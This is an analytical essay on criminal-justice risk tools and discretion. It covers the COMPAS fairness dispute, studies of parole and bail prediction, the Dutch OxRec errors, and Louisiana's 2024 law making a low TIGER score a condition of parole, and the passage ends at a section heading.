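Northpointe developed COMPAS in the late 1990s to help manage people in the correctional system, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American courts later used it for sentencing, although it was not designed for that. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged black defendants about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, which could be true even if ProPublica's finding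 was correct.

A second group of 1,000 applicants, of whom 40 per cent would reoffend, shows why. The tool again correctly classifies 70 per cent of those who would reoffend and 70 per cent of those who would not. It flags 280 of the 400 reoffenders and 180 of the 600 others, so 61 per cent of its flags are right, compared with 37 per cent in the first group. The error rates are the same in both groups, but a person labelled "high risk" is more likely to reoffend if they belong to the second.

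The tool could make the label mean 61 per cent in both groups by applying a stricter cut-off to the first. It might then flag 50 of that group's 200 reoffenders and 32 of its 800 others. Now the label is consistent, but a harmless person has a 30 per cent chance of a false flag in the second group and a 4 per cent chance in the first. No cleverer cut-off can avoid this, because of a simple identity:

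odds that a flag is right = odds of reoffending in the group × (share of reoffenders flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

If two groups reoffend at different rates and a risk tool has the same false positive and false negative rates for both, the share of people it flags who go on to reoffend must differ between the groups. That share can be equal only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool makes no mistakes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) credits the general proof to Chouldechova and an extension to Kleinberg and colleagues.

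A better formula could not have settled the COMPAS dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires. Equal false-positive rates protect people who would not reoffend from being locked up more often because of their group. But they can require different cut-offs for different groups, so that two people with the same risk are treated differently. In custody decisions, equal false-positive rates seem more important than equal cut-offs, because false positives harm people who would not have reoffended.

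The difference in recorded reoffending may come partly from policing. Pollanen proves, for a simplified tool that counts risk factors, that heavier policing makes a score less precise even if two groups commit violence equally often. Harmless people in the heavily policed group are arrested more often, so more of them score above the cut-off.

### What refused prisoners would have done

We can know what all 1,000 applicants would have done only because they are invented. A real board learns how the people it released behaved, but never learns how the people it refused would have behaved. A tool trained on the released group may therefore misjudge the rest. If a panel refuses a man because he threatened someone during the hearing, and the database doesn't record threats, the tool will treat him as an ordinary applicant and underestimate his risk. Researchers call this the selective labels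 problem.

Missing outcomes also give parole boards a political reason to refuse too many people. When a board refuses someone harmless, no event reveals the mistake, and the prisoner can't prove that he would have stayed out of trouble. But a board can be blamed when someone it releases commits a violent crime. In 2008, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the state's parole system after two parolees shot and killed two police officers. Berk's account of the forecasting tool that came out of this period appears below.

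### The evidence that machines predict better

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to get round the problem, using bail decisions in New York City. Some judges there release many more defendants than others, so the researchers could check their model against people whom a strict judge would have jailed but a lenient one released. In their simulations, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

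"Crime" here mostly meant missing a court date. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, explains that the risk of this was the only legal ground for the release decision in the city's non-felony cases. The researchers also did not examine whether to set bail or how much to set. Their results are strong evidence that judges ranked defendants badly by risk of absconding, but much weaker evidence about who is dangerous. Later work by Ashesh Rambachan, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, is more cautious. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, which falls well short of showing that most do.

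*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) examined New York's parole board using a model trained on 4,168 men released between 2012 and 2015, when the board was granting about 20 per cent of applications. The men the board refused had much the same predicted risks as the men it released. If the model was even roughly right, the board was hardly sorting people by risk.

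The obvious objection is that the board knew something the model didn't. Laqueur and Copus tested this in three ways:

1. They compared second hearings with a model of the board's own decisions. It gave refused men an average 20 per cent chance of release, and 24 per cent won release at their next hearing. Hidden damning facts should have pushed that number down.
2. They followed 6,784 men whom the board refused but who left prison when their sentences ran out. The model predicted that 9 per cent would face a violent felony arrest within three years. The real figure was 11.7 per cent.
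3. They looked at 2017, when the board's release rate jumped to 31 per cent. The model predicted that 15 per cent would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 per cent were.

The model missed some risk, so Laqueur and Copus repeated the calculation assuming that the men the board refused were twice as dangerous as predicted. Even then, the board could have released 49 per cent of applicants instead of 20 without raising either the overall or the violent arrest rate. It could also have eliminated racial disparities in release rates while keeping almost all of these gains.

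This is the most persuasive of the three studies, but its second test leaves out many of the prisoners with the most serious convictions, because a man serving fifteen years to life never reaches the end of his sentence. Laqueur and Copus also stress that the board may lawfully consider things other than risk and that they do not advocate using their model to make parole decisions.

Both New York studies are simulations, but Pennsylvania's parole board actually received machine forecasts, phased in during the second half of 2012. Each forecast put a prisoner in one of three categories: arrest for a violent crime, arrest for a non-violent crime, or no arrest. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compares 10,381 people paroled before and after the change, allowing for the trend over time. Relative to no arrest, the odds of arrest fell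 by 34% for a violent crime and by 19% for a non-violent crime. Based on the odds Berk gives for the period just before the forecasts, that is about one fewer violent arrest and four fewer non-violent arrests for every 100 people released.

It is less clear that the forecasts caused this. The board released 62 per cent of first-time applicants without them and 58 per cent with them, and the kinds of people it released barely changed. Berk suggests that the board nevertheless released different individuals. Using a model of the board's decisions, he estimates that the forecasts would have changed its mind in about 29 per cent of cases. But he reports that models of this kind got about 30 per cent of the board's decisions wrong anyway, so the apparent changes of mind could just be the model's mistakes. The board's members had also had the forecasts explained to them at length, which may have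 made them read ordinary files more carefully. Berk's study suggests that forecasts can help a board that keeps the final decision, but neither he nor the New York researchers tested a machine that decided alone.

### The argument for holding people on a score

Suppose that the evidence is as good as its supporters think. To get from there to a prisoner whom a machine may keep in a cell takes four premises:

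1. The score is accurate.
2. The rate at which a group reoffends can justify holding one of its members.
3. Fixed facts about a person's past may decide their future.
4. The machine need only do better than the human it replaces.

### Is the score accurate?

Software that predicts reoffending can contain errors that go undetected for years. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch inspectorate, found that the probation service's tool, OxRec, had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who had not been in prison. It had also used the wrong weight for drug problems. Both errors had been there since the tool's launch in 2018, through about seven years of daily use.

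The inspectorate calculated the effect by running all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs through the correct and the faulty versions. The faults, together with two inputs missing from the Dutch version, made the general risk category wrong for 21 per cent of combinations, and usually too low. The category for violent reoffending was wrong for about 6 per cent. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) put the errors at about a quarter of the service's recommendations. The simulation can't support that claim, because it weighted every combination equally regardless of how many people it described, and the number of people who got the wrong label is unknown.

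The tool would have had other problems even with correct code. The weights came from data on Swedes who were in prison between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service applied them to suspects and to people who had never been to prison. It also defined eleven of the thirteen inputs differently from the developers. For example, it counted volunteers and people caring for children as employed. It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it underestimated the risk of reoffending for people with psychosis.

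These differences probably weakened the tool. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. Because the tool tended to overestimate risk in the Netherlands, the developer lowered everyone's result by the same factor. This corrected the average, but Pollanen proves that such rescaling can't make a tool better at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders.

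A defender can fairly reply that engineers can fix faulty software. Because OxRec's formula was public, the inspectorate could find and measure its errors, which nobody can do with the private habits of a parole board member. The government told parliament that use of OxRec would pause, and new weights based on Dutch data might well improve it. Singh and Castillo built models for Catalonia from more than 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi is currently based on. Their models were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi.

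Violence is harder to predict because it is rare. Pollanen puts the rate of arrest for violent felonies before trial at 2 to 5 per cent in most American jurisdictions. At 3 per cent, a flag is right half the time only if the tool is 32 times as likely to flag someone who will be violent as someone who won't. Current tools are only about 2 to 6 times as likely, so a court using them would have to detain between 6 and 17 people to prevent one violent offence.

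This limit applies to any method, including human judgement, but it depends on how much information the method has. A language model that read a whole dossier might find signs that no thirteen-item form could record. Its accuracy would probably still be limited, because much of what leads to a new crime, such as losing a job or meeting an old friend, hasn't happened yet on the day of the hearing.

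### From the group to the person

Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a group and, as Burgess warned, leaves open what any one member of it will do.

Suppose that 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacked an officer, and the cameras failed to record which ones. Each prisoner is 95 per cent likely to be guilty. Yet most people would think it wrong to punish a man on that basis, because the evidence would be the same if he had done nothing. If 95 per cent is not enough to punish him, 37 per cent seems far too low to justify holding someone.

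Supporters of risk scores can reasonably answer that holding someone to prevent a crime is not punishment. Public health officials may quarantine a traveller who has probably not caught the disease. Any prediction of what a person will do, including a psychologist's opinion formed over years of treating offenders, relies on what similar people have done. Anyone who rejects group rates altogether would have to give up preventive custody, whoever makes the decision.

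How far this answer applies depends on the person's legal position. A prisoner seeking parole is still serving a court's sentence for a proven crime. A false positive denies him early release, which is a serious loss, but the court had already authorised his confinement. Someone awaiting trial has not been convicted, and the forecast may be the whole reason for holding them. Pollanen, citing work by the legal scholar Mayson, notes that American law has never settled what probability of a future crime justifies detention before trial. Until a legislature or court settles it, a machine that detained people would apply a standard chosen by whoever set its cut-off.

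Two equally accurate models can also make different predictions about the same person, which makes the result look arbitrary. Singh and Castillo found that the predictions of such models for Catalonia agreed much more than in the theoretical worst case. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any model assigns when the predictions differ. That is a sensible way to give people the benefit of the doubt, but it would not help a harmless prisoner whom every model flags as high risk.

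### Facts nobody can change

When a risk score is based on fixed facts, a prisoner can be left with no way to lower it except waiting. Dutch probation officers use a tool called STATIC-99R for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. Its ten questions cover such things as earlier convictions, whether any victim was a stranger and whether the man has ever lived with a partner for two years. Most answers add a point or nothing, and more than five points means high risk. The man can't undo any of this, but his score can fall as he ages, because the tool deducts one or three points from men over 40.

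A companion tool, STABLE-2007, measures things that can change, such as impulsiveness, hostility and loneliness. Under the probation service's manual, the fixed score sets the starting category, and a low or high STABLE-2007 result moves it by one level. Years of successful treatment may therefore lower a man's category by only one level.

The usual defence of using a prisoner's past conduct is that it predicts future conduct, and ignoring it would mean releasing more dangerous people and holding more harmless ones. Developers can also make sure that progress counts. Singh and Castillo constrain their models so that rehabilitation can never raise a prisoner's score and should lower it. This is an improvement, but it guarantees only the direction of the change, so a prisoner might complete every course on offer and remain above the cut-off because of what he did at nineteen.

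Some facts used to predict reoffending are objectionable because they have little to do with the person's conduct. OxRec's neighbourhood score and income level may lead to discrimination against people from migrant backgrounds, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. The Dutch government maintained in a written answer published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions, and said that the probation service was looking into possible discrimination. Even if the law permits it, holding someone longer because he comes from a poor street punishes him for his neighbours' behaviour.

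But human boards also hold people because of their past, and they don't necessarily rely on the facts that predict reoffending. In the New York data, about 1 per cent of parolees convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12 per cent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Laqueur and Copus suspect that the board was punishing the original crime again or protecting itself from a scandal. A machine that considered only risk would release many of the murderers and hold many of the burglars. People who find that outrageous think that a parole decision should reflect how much punishment someone deserves, which no forecast can measure.

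### Does the machine only have to beat the human?

For a century, comparisons of human and mechanical prediction have favoured the mechanical. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) recounts how Burgess used the records of 1,000 men to compare his table for predicting parole violations with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists. Of the prisoners the first psychiatrist expected to violate parole, 30 per cent did so. For the second, the figure was 51 per cent. The table predicted violations better than the first psychiatrist and success on parole better than the second.

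More recent comparisons find a smaller gap between tools and people. Castillo Ocaranza reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. That accuracy hardly justifies giving a tool the power to keep anyone in prison.

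Defenders of the premise can still say that somebody has to decide. If a board wrongly refuses 300 people and a machine would wrongly refuse 240, keeping the board on principle means 60 more people wrongly stay in prison, and it would be hard to justify that to them.

Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed. A careless board member affects only the cases they hear, and a colleague may notice. OxRec's swapped formulas affected every case in the country, and no result stood out because everyone got the same faulty calculation. A machine that replaced a whole board would need to be more than slightly better on average to make up for this.

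Instead of leaving the decision to a parole board or a machine, a state could release everyone who has a hearing. Laqueur and Copus estimate that if New York had done this between 2012 and 2015, 35 per cent would have been arrested within three years, compared with 31 per cent of those the board did release. The arrest rate for violent felonies would have been 8 per cent rather than 6.9. Releasing more people would still have meant more crimes in total, but the small difference in rates suggests that the board's selection achieved little. A machine could therefore do much better than the board and still hold many people without good reason.

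The case for machines is therefore much stronger when they can only let people out. If a tool could only order the release of low-risk prisoners whom a board had refused, its mistakes might endanger the public but could not cause more people to be wrongly held. The New York findings support that kind of authority fairly directly, because they mainly show that the board was refusing people it could safely have released.

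A person's risk of reoffending also depends on what happens after release. Castillo Ocaranza notes that early release generally reduces reoffending, because people on parole can get help finding work and have a strong incentive to stay away from drugs and alcohol. *The Actuary's Final Word* quotes critics who complain that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem doesn't help anyone "discover better interventions". An English parole panel at least considers how the authorities could manage a prisoner's risk outside prison. A man with a 40 per cent chance of reoffending if he leaves with nowhere to live might have a much lower chance if he had a room and a job. A custodian that could only read his score would keep him in prison when it might have found him somewhere to stay.

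## Discretion in sentencing and parole

A parole panel needs discretion under the law to consider whether a prisoner has somewhere to live and a job to go to. Reformers have spent half a century trying to take that discretion away from judges and parole boards, often for good reasons, and Louisiana has now replaced part of it with a computer score.

### Weak and strong discretion

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only where surrounding rules leave a space. He used the example of a sergeant to distinguish kinds of discretion. If a lieutenant orders the sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to judge who meets that standard. Dworkin called this weak discretion, and he used the same term for an official whose decision nobody can overturn. If the lieutenant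 says to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for choosing. We can still criticise him for picking the five he dislikes, even though he has not disobeyed the order.

The English Parole Board has mostly weak discretion, since the law sets the test, public protection, and the board judges who meets it. Louisiana's statute lists the factors its parole board must consider, from the offence to the prisoner's attitude in prison, but contains no formula for weighing them.

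Discretion allows arbitrary decisions, meaning ones that depend on something irrelevant to the purpose of the power, such as which judge was on duty. But rules can be arbitrary too. From 1986, American federal law set the same five-year minimum sentence for selling 5 grams of crack cocaine as for selling 500 grams of powder cocaine, and every judge who applied it correctly produced the same indefensible result.

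Discretion differs from mercy. A judge can use discretion to impose a harsher sentence than usual, and a parole board that frees a prisoner because he is safe to release has answered the legal question correctly rather than shown mercy.

### The case against discretion

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, made the classic complaint about judges' sentencing discretion in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). Federal statutes then often let a judge choose anything from probation to decades in prison without giving reasons. Frankel called these powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to live under law. He wanted a national commission to write sentencing rules. He also wanted a checklist of relevant factors, with numerical grading wherever possible.

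A year later Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States and asked what sentence each would impose. Because the files were identical, any differences in the sentences came from the judges. For one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

The most famous evidence against discretion is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two meal breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. They granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. The paper suggests that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easy option of leaving a prisoner where he is.

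Critics have good reasons to doubt that explanation. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) asked people who worked in the system how the boards ordered their cases, and learned that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. They won about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

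Andreas Glöckner (2016) found another problem, which is that favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore hear mostly weak cases at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce much of the apparent drop in favourable rulings. The size of the drop should also have aroused suspicion, since few psychological effects are large enough to cut a rate from 65 per cent to nearly zero in a couple of hours.

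The meal-break study is therefore weak evidence that hungry judges keep people in prison. The case against discretion doesn't depend on it, because the extortion file is much better evidence. A machine that doesn't get tired would remove any effect of meal breaks, but a tired judge is a smaller problem than a judge who would give twenty years regardless of the time of day.

### What happened when Congress restricted judges

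Congress largely adopted Frankel's plan in 1984. It created a Sentencing Commission and abolished federal parole for new offences, and the commission's guidelines took effect in November 1987. The guidelines use a table with 43 levels of seriousness on one side and six categories of criminal history on the other, and the judge finds the sentencing range where they meet. At level 20, a first offender gets a range of 33 to 41 months, while someone with the longest record gets 70 to 87 months. Judges could go outside the range only if a case had a feature that the commission had not adequately considered.

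The guidelines made judges' sentences more alike, though the improvement was modest for such an elaborate system. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared judges in the same courthouses, who receive cases more or less at random. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. In the first years afterwards, the difference was about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months.

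Meanwhile, Congress passed more mandatory minimum sentences, which a judge can't go below even when the guidelines would allow it. The minimum depends on the charge, and prosecutors choose the charge. They can also offer to drop that charge if the defendant pleads guilty, and only they can ask for a sentence below the minimum as a reward for helping an investigation. Prosecutors usually make these decisions in private without explaining them to anyone, whereas judges sentence in open court and a higher court can review their decisions.

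In 2004 Paul Cassell, a federal judge in Utah, sentenced 24-year-old Weldon Angelos to 55 years in prison. Angelos had sold marijuana to an informant three times, for about $350 each time. Prosecutors had offered him a plea bargain of around 15 years. When he refused, they added gun charges because he had possessed firearms during the period of the sales. The law required five years for the first gun count and 25 for each of the next two, served one after another, so Cassell could not impose less than 55 years. He called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational." Angelos left prison in 2016, and Congress narrowed the rule on repeated gun counts in 2018.

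The two possible sentences differed by 40 years, more than the judges' sentences did in the extortion experiment, because of what the prosecutor chose to charge. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr (2014) found a similar pattern across the federal system. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes, and prosecutors' initial charging decisions explained most of the gap. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high for black defendants.

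The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). Judges had been raising sentences based on facts no jury had found, which violated the right to a jury trial. They still have to consult the guidelines but can depart from them. Crystal Yang (2014) studied almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges doubled after the change. Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* widened the racial gap in sentencing. Yang found in other work that the gap between black and white defendants grew after the ruling, while Starr and Rehavi, who followed cases from arrest onwards, found no evidence that the ruling had increased it.

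Yang's result is good evidence that binding rules make judges more consistent. But the usual measure of disparity compares one judge with another, so it doesn't capture differences that prosecutors create before the case reaches a judge. A computer that applied the guidelines and the mandatory minimums perfectly would also have given Angelos 55 years.

### What rules leave out

H. L. A. Hart, the English philosopher whose theory of law Dworkin attacked, gave two reasons why legislators can't settle everything in advance. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they often haven't decided what they want until a case comes up. Congress presumably meant the 25-year gun penalty for people who went back to armed crime after a conviction. It had probably never considered a first offender with three counts in one indictment.

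Legislators can write exceptions once they notice a problem, but by then someone has already been harmed by it and may still be in prison. Louisiana's legislature voted unanimously in 2021 to let prosecutors and defence lawyers agree to reduce excessive sentences, many of them imposed under the state's "three strikes" law for relatively minor crimes. The state's highest court struck down the measure by four votes to three, according to ProPublica's *Louisiana Supreme Court Overturns Reform Law Meant to Fix Three Strikes Sentences*.

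A formula built from past cases can respond only to facts that someone chose to record. A language model might do better, because it could identify a prisoner's blindness as relevant even if no designer had thought of blindness. But this could help the prisoner only if the model had the authority to depart from the rules, and it would then be exercising discretion too.

### TIGER before 2024

Louisiana's score, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), began in a 2014 federal programme to help states reduce their prison populations. The corrections department developed it with researchers at Louisiana State University, using a $1.75 million grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that "the whole purpose of this was to slow down the revolving door," and that prisons were supposed to give the highest-risk prisoners plenty of addiction counselling, therapy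 and job training.

LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) gives the developers' account of TIGER. The state's previous tool had 13 questions and was right 62 per cent of the time. It rated most prisoners medium risk, which gave the board little reason to release anyone. TIGER drew on 15 years of data about more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons and was at least 80 per cent accurate.

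The article doesn't define accuracy, but one baseline is a tool that predicts nobody will return to prison. About 42 per cent of the people Louisiana released were returning within five years, so such a tool would have been right 58 per cent of the time. By that standard, the old tool was almost useless and TIGER was a considerable improvement.

Some prisoners benefited from low risk scores. Andrew Hundley was sentenced to life at 15 for second-degree murder, and a low score helped him win parole after 19 years. Law students also cited low scores when arguing for their clients' release. Louisiana's prison population fell by almost a quarter in about three years. Louisiana State University credits its researchers with part of that decline, but a 2017 law had also made many more people eligible for parole.

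TIGER's inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. They don't include what prisoners have done to rehabilitate themselves. This omission matters less if the score is used to decide who needs drug treatment. But someone who completes the treatment keeps the same score, so a parole board that relies on the score will never learn that the treatment worked.

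### What the 2024 law changed

The statute already included the low-risk score before this law, but the score served a different purpose. The law is usually summarized as making a low score a condition of parole.

Under the board's policy *Voting/Votes Required* (2021), a three-member panel could grant parole by two votes to one if the prisoner met certain conditions. These included a clean disciplinary record for a year, 100 hours of preparation for release, some education and a low-risk score. Prisoners who didn't meet them all, including anyone without a low-risk score, could still get parole but normally needed all three votes.

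Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which took effect on 1 August 2024, made most of that list compulsory for parole. It also required a unanimous vote, where two votes to one had been enough for low-risk prisoners, and extended the required clean disciplinary record from one year to three. Moderate-risk prisoners could no longer get parole.

The legislature requires the 100 hours of preparation only "if such programming is available" at the prison, because it would be unfair to require a class that doesn't exist. The score requirement has no such exception, even though the score counts a prisoner's age at first arrest, which is equally outside his control.

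The law restricted the board's power to release people but increased its power to keep them in prison. The board may now cancel a grant of parole at any time before the prisoner leaves, for any reason it considers appropriate. Most people serving sentences for violent or sexual crimes must wait five years after a refusal for another hearing. Senator Patrick McMath and the other sponsors cannot have objected to discretion itself, since they gave the board more discretion to deny release.

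A companion measure, summarised in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ended parole for almost all offences committed from the same date. The score therefore matters mainly for people who committed crimes before August 2024, and their number will shrink every year.

### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores, including Calvin Alexander's hearing.

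Two months before his September parole hearing, Alexander learned by letter that he had been rated a moderate risk and was no longer eligible. He was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, and his daughter had made up a room for him in her New Orleans home. But earlier parole violations count heavily in the risk score, and decades before, he had violated his parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out past his curfew.

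Alonzo Allen had the same moderate rating and a similar criminal history. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and had lost his parole twice. In prison he had been written up for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But his hearing was in 2021. The warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes after he could no longer earn time off for them. Board member Alvin Roche' asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him nearly four years later, he was sober, working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

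Allen's success alone doesn't prove that his score was wrong. Many people rated "moderate risk" will do well, and reporters looking for a contrast with Alexander had reason to choose someone who had done well. Alexander might also have been denied parole even with a hearing, because the board that would have heard him was much less willing to grant it than Allen's.

The comparison does show what information the new rule excludes. The warden had watched Allen for years, but the formula included nothing the warden knew. In Alexander's case, it left out that he could hardly see and could not walk. A board might have decided that this made him safe, or that he could still deal drugs from a wheelchair, but either decision would have been a judgement about him as an individual. Keith Jones, a former board member, asked "Why have a parole board?" if a score that prisoners can't influence overrides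 it.

### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score

Louisiana paroled 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, and 185 in his first two years, according to ProPublica. That is a fall of 78 per cent. Several things changed at once, so the fall that critics of the score cite may not be due to the score alone.

The number of hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48 per cent to 26. At the old rate, the 714 hearings would have freed about 340 people. Fewer hearings can therefore explain the drop in people paroled from 858 to about 340, and a stricter board can explain the further drop to 185.

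The score can't explain why the board became stricter. It screens out the riskiest applicants before the board hears them, so the remaining cases should have been easier to grant, but the success rate nearly halved.

Requiring a unanimous vote is part of the reason. If three members each vote yes in 60 per cent of cases, independently of one another, a majority will say yes about 65 per cent of the time, but all three will do so only 22 per cent of the time. Real members hear the same evidence and agree more often than that, so the effect is smaller. The unanimity requirement was probably decisive for Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed as a young man. In 2025, two of the three panel members voted to free him, and Steve Prator, a former sheriff and police chief, voted no.

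New members also affect the board's decisions. Landry appointed five of the seven, and two of those five, Prator and Carolyn Stapleton, voted for parole in only about 21 per cent of cases. The chair, who had led the board since 2012, voted for it nearly twice as often. Ray Soileau was in prison for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother and the local assistant police chief asked the board to release him, and four of the five members who voted agreed, but Stapleton refused. Because Soileau had assaulted an officer, he would have needed a unanimous vote under the old law too, so Stapleton's vote would have kept him in prison even without the new rule. The new rule did lengthen his wait for another hearing from two years to five.

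The score is one of several causes of the fall in hearings. The 2017 law had produced a surge of eligible prisoners, and fewer remained once the board had dealt with them. WWNO (2023), citing the Prison Policy Initiative, reported that paroles had already fallen by 59 per cent between 2019 and 2022. The remaining prisoners had also committed more serious crimes. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the share convicted of violent offences at about 43 per cent in 2012 and more than 55 per cent in 2025. The board's new members also spent the first months of 2024 in training, so hearings did not resume until 20 March, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

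The yearly figures allow a rough estimate of how much the August 2024 rules added to the decline in hearings. The board decided 343 cases in 2024 and 391 in 2025, or about 33 a month in 2025. If it worked at that pace from August to December 2024, it must have decided about 41 a month between March and July, before the new rules applied. It had averaged 74 a month in the two years before Landry took office. If so, most of the decline came before the score became a bar. The three-year disciplinary rule, which began on the same day, must also account for some of the later decline.

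The 70 cancelled hearings would have led to only about 34 releases at the old board's success rate, and about 18 at the new board's. The score may have prevented many more releases, because these figures leave out everyone whose score kept them from getting a hearing date, and nobody has published that number. But if Louisiana repealed the score rule and kept the same board and the unanimous vote requirement, most applicants would probably still be denied parole.

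### The lawmakers' reasons

McMath told a Senate committee that hopeless petitions were taking up the board's time and delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. A score could help the board sort petitions, as hospitals sort patients on arrival. But the number of cases before the board fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023, and nearly half of those it heard in the last two years of that period ended in parole. If hopeless petitions had been taking up most of the board's time, it would have refused far more of the cases it heard.

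Governor Landry's main argument was public safety. He blamed violent crime on programmes that returned unreformed criminals to the streets, and said they came back to prison "again and again". According to the state's own figures, however, 22.2 per cent of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3 per cent of those who served their full sentences. The difference suggests that the parole board was good at choosing whom to release, which Landry doubted. It doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, because the board chose the safer prisoners in the first place.

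Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, gave a better argument, which is that the reforms "reflect the will of the citizens of Louisiana". An elected legislature is entitled to decide who may apply for parole, and many exclude whole classes of prisoners by offence. A public rule also applies to everyone alike, whoever is on the panel. If Frankel was right to want such rules for judges, it is hard to see why parole boards should be exempt.

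When a rule excludes people from parole by offence, the judge and the defendant at least know what the sentence will mean. Alexander's judge could not have known that a score invented later would bar Alexander from parole. Several legal scholars, including Sonja Starr, think the law may therefore violate the constitutional ban on increasing punishment retroactively.

The state could answer that nobody in Louisiana has a right to parole, and the Supreme Court has let other states lengthen the wait between hearings for people already in prison. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995) and *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Court considered whether a change created a significant risk of longer punishment. But in both cases the Court gave weight to the parole board's power to hear a deserving prisoner sooner. Louisiana's board can't do that for someone with a moderate score. The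 state would have had a stronger case if it had left the board more discretion.

The score also keeps fewer dangerous people in prison than its supporters might expect, because some of the people it bars from parole consideration must still be released early under the laws on time off for good behaviour. The board now reviews their files to see whether they need special conditions of supervision, such as help with a particular problem. This is much closer to what TIGER's designers intended.

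### Changes since the law passed

The legislature has since changed parole but kept the score. Louisiana's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) created a separate parole hearing for prisoners whom the federal government intends to deport. It excludes people serving sentences for sex offences and the more serious violent crimes, and requires both the governor and the local district attorney to approve the hearing. The listed conditions do not include a low-risk score. The legislature was willing to rely on officials' judgement in these cases, provided that the prisoner would leave the country.

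The main statute still required a low-risk rating in the summer of 2026. *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a review of that year's session by Parole Project, which Hundley now runs, describes useful but small reforms. Prisoners with conditional parole, for example, now have 24 months instead of nine to finish the courses they need before release. Hundley did not see the reforms as a sign of "a broader change in direction".

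A lawsuit filed in August 2026 accuses Louisiana's prison system of holding people past their release dates, after a state audit found that officials had no adequate way of calculating those dates (WBRZ's *Lawsuit accuses Louisiana prison system of delaying inmates' release* (2026)). Calculating a release date involves almost no discretion. As Louisiana abolishes parole, more prisoners' freedom will depend on that calculation.

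The larger cost may come later. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. So far the population has risen by only about 1,700 under Landry, and the forecast covers the whole rollback, not just the score. But parole is one of the few ways a state can correct a sentence that turns out to be longer than necessary, and a state that gives it up has to pay for the extra years.

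### Where the discretion went

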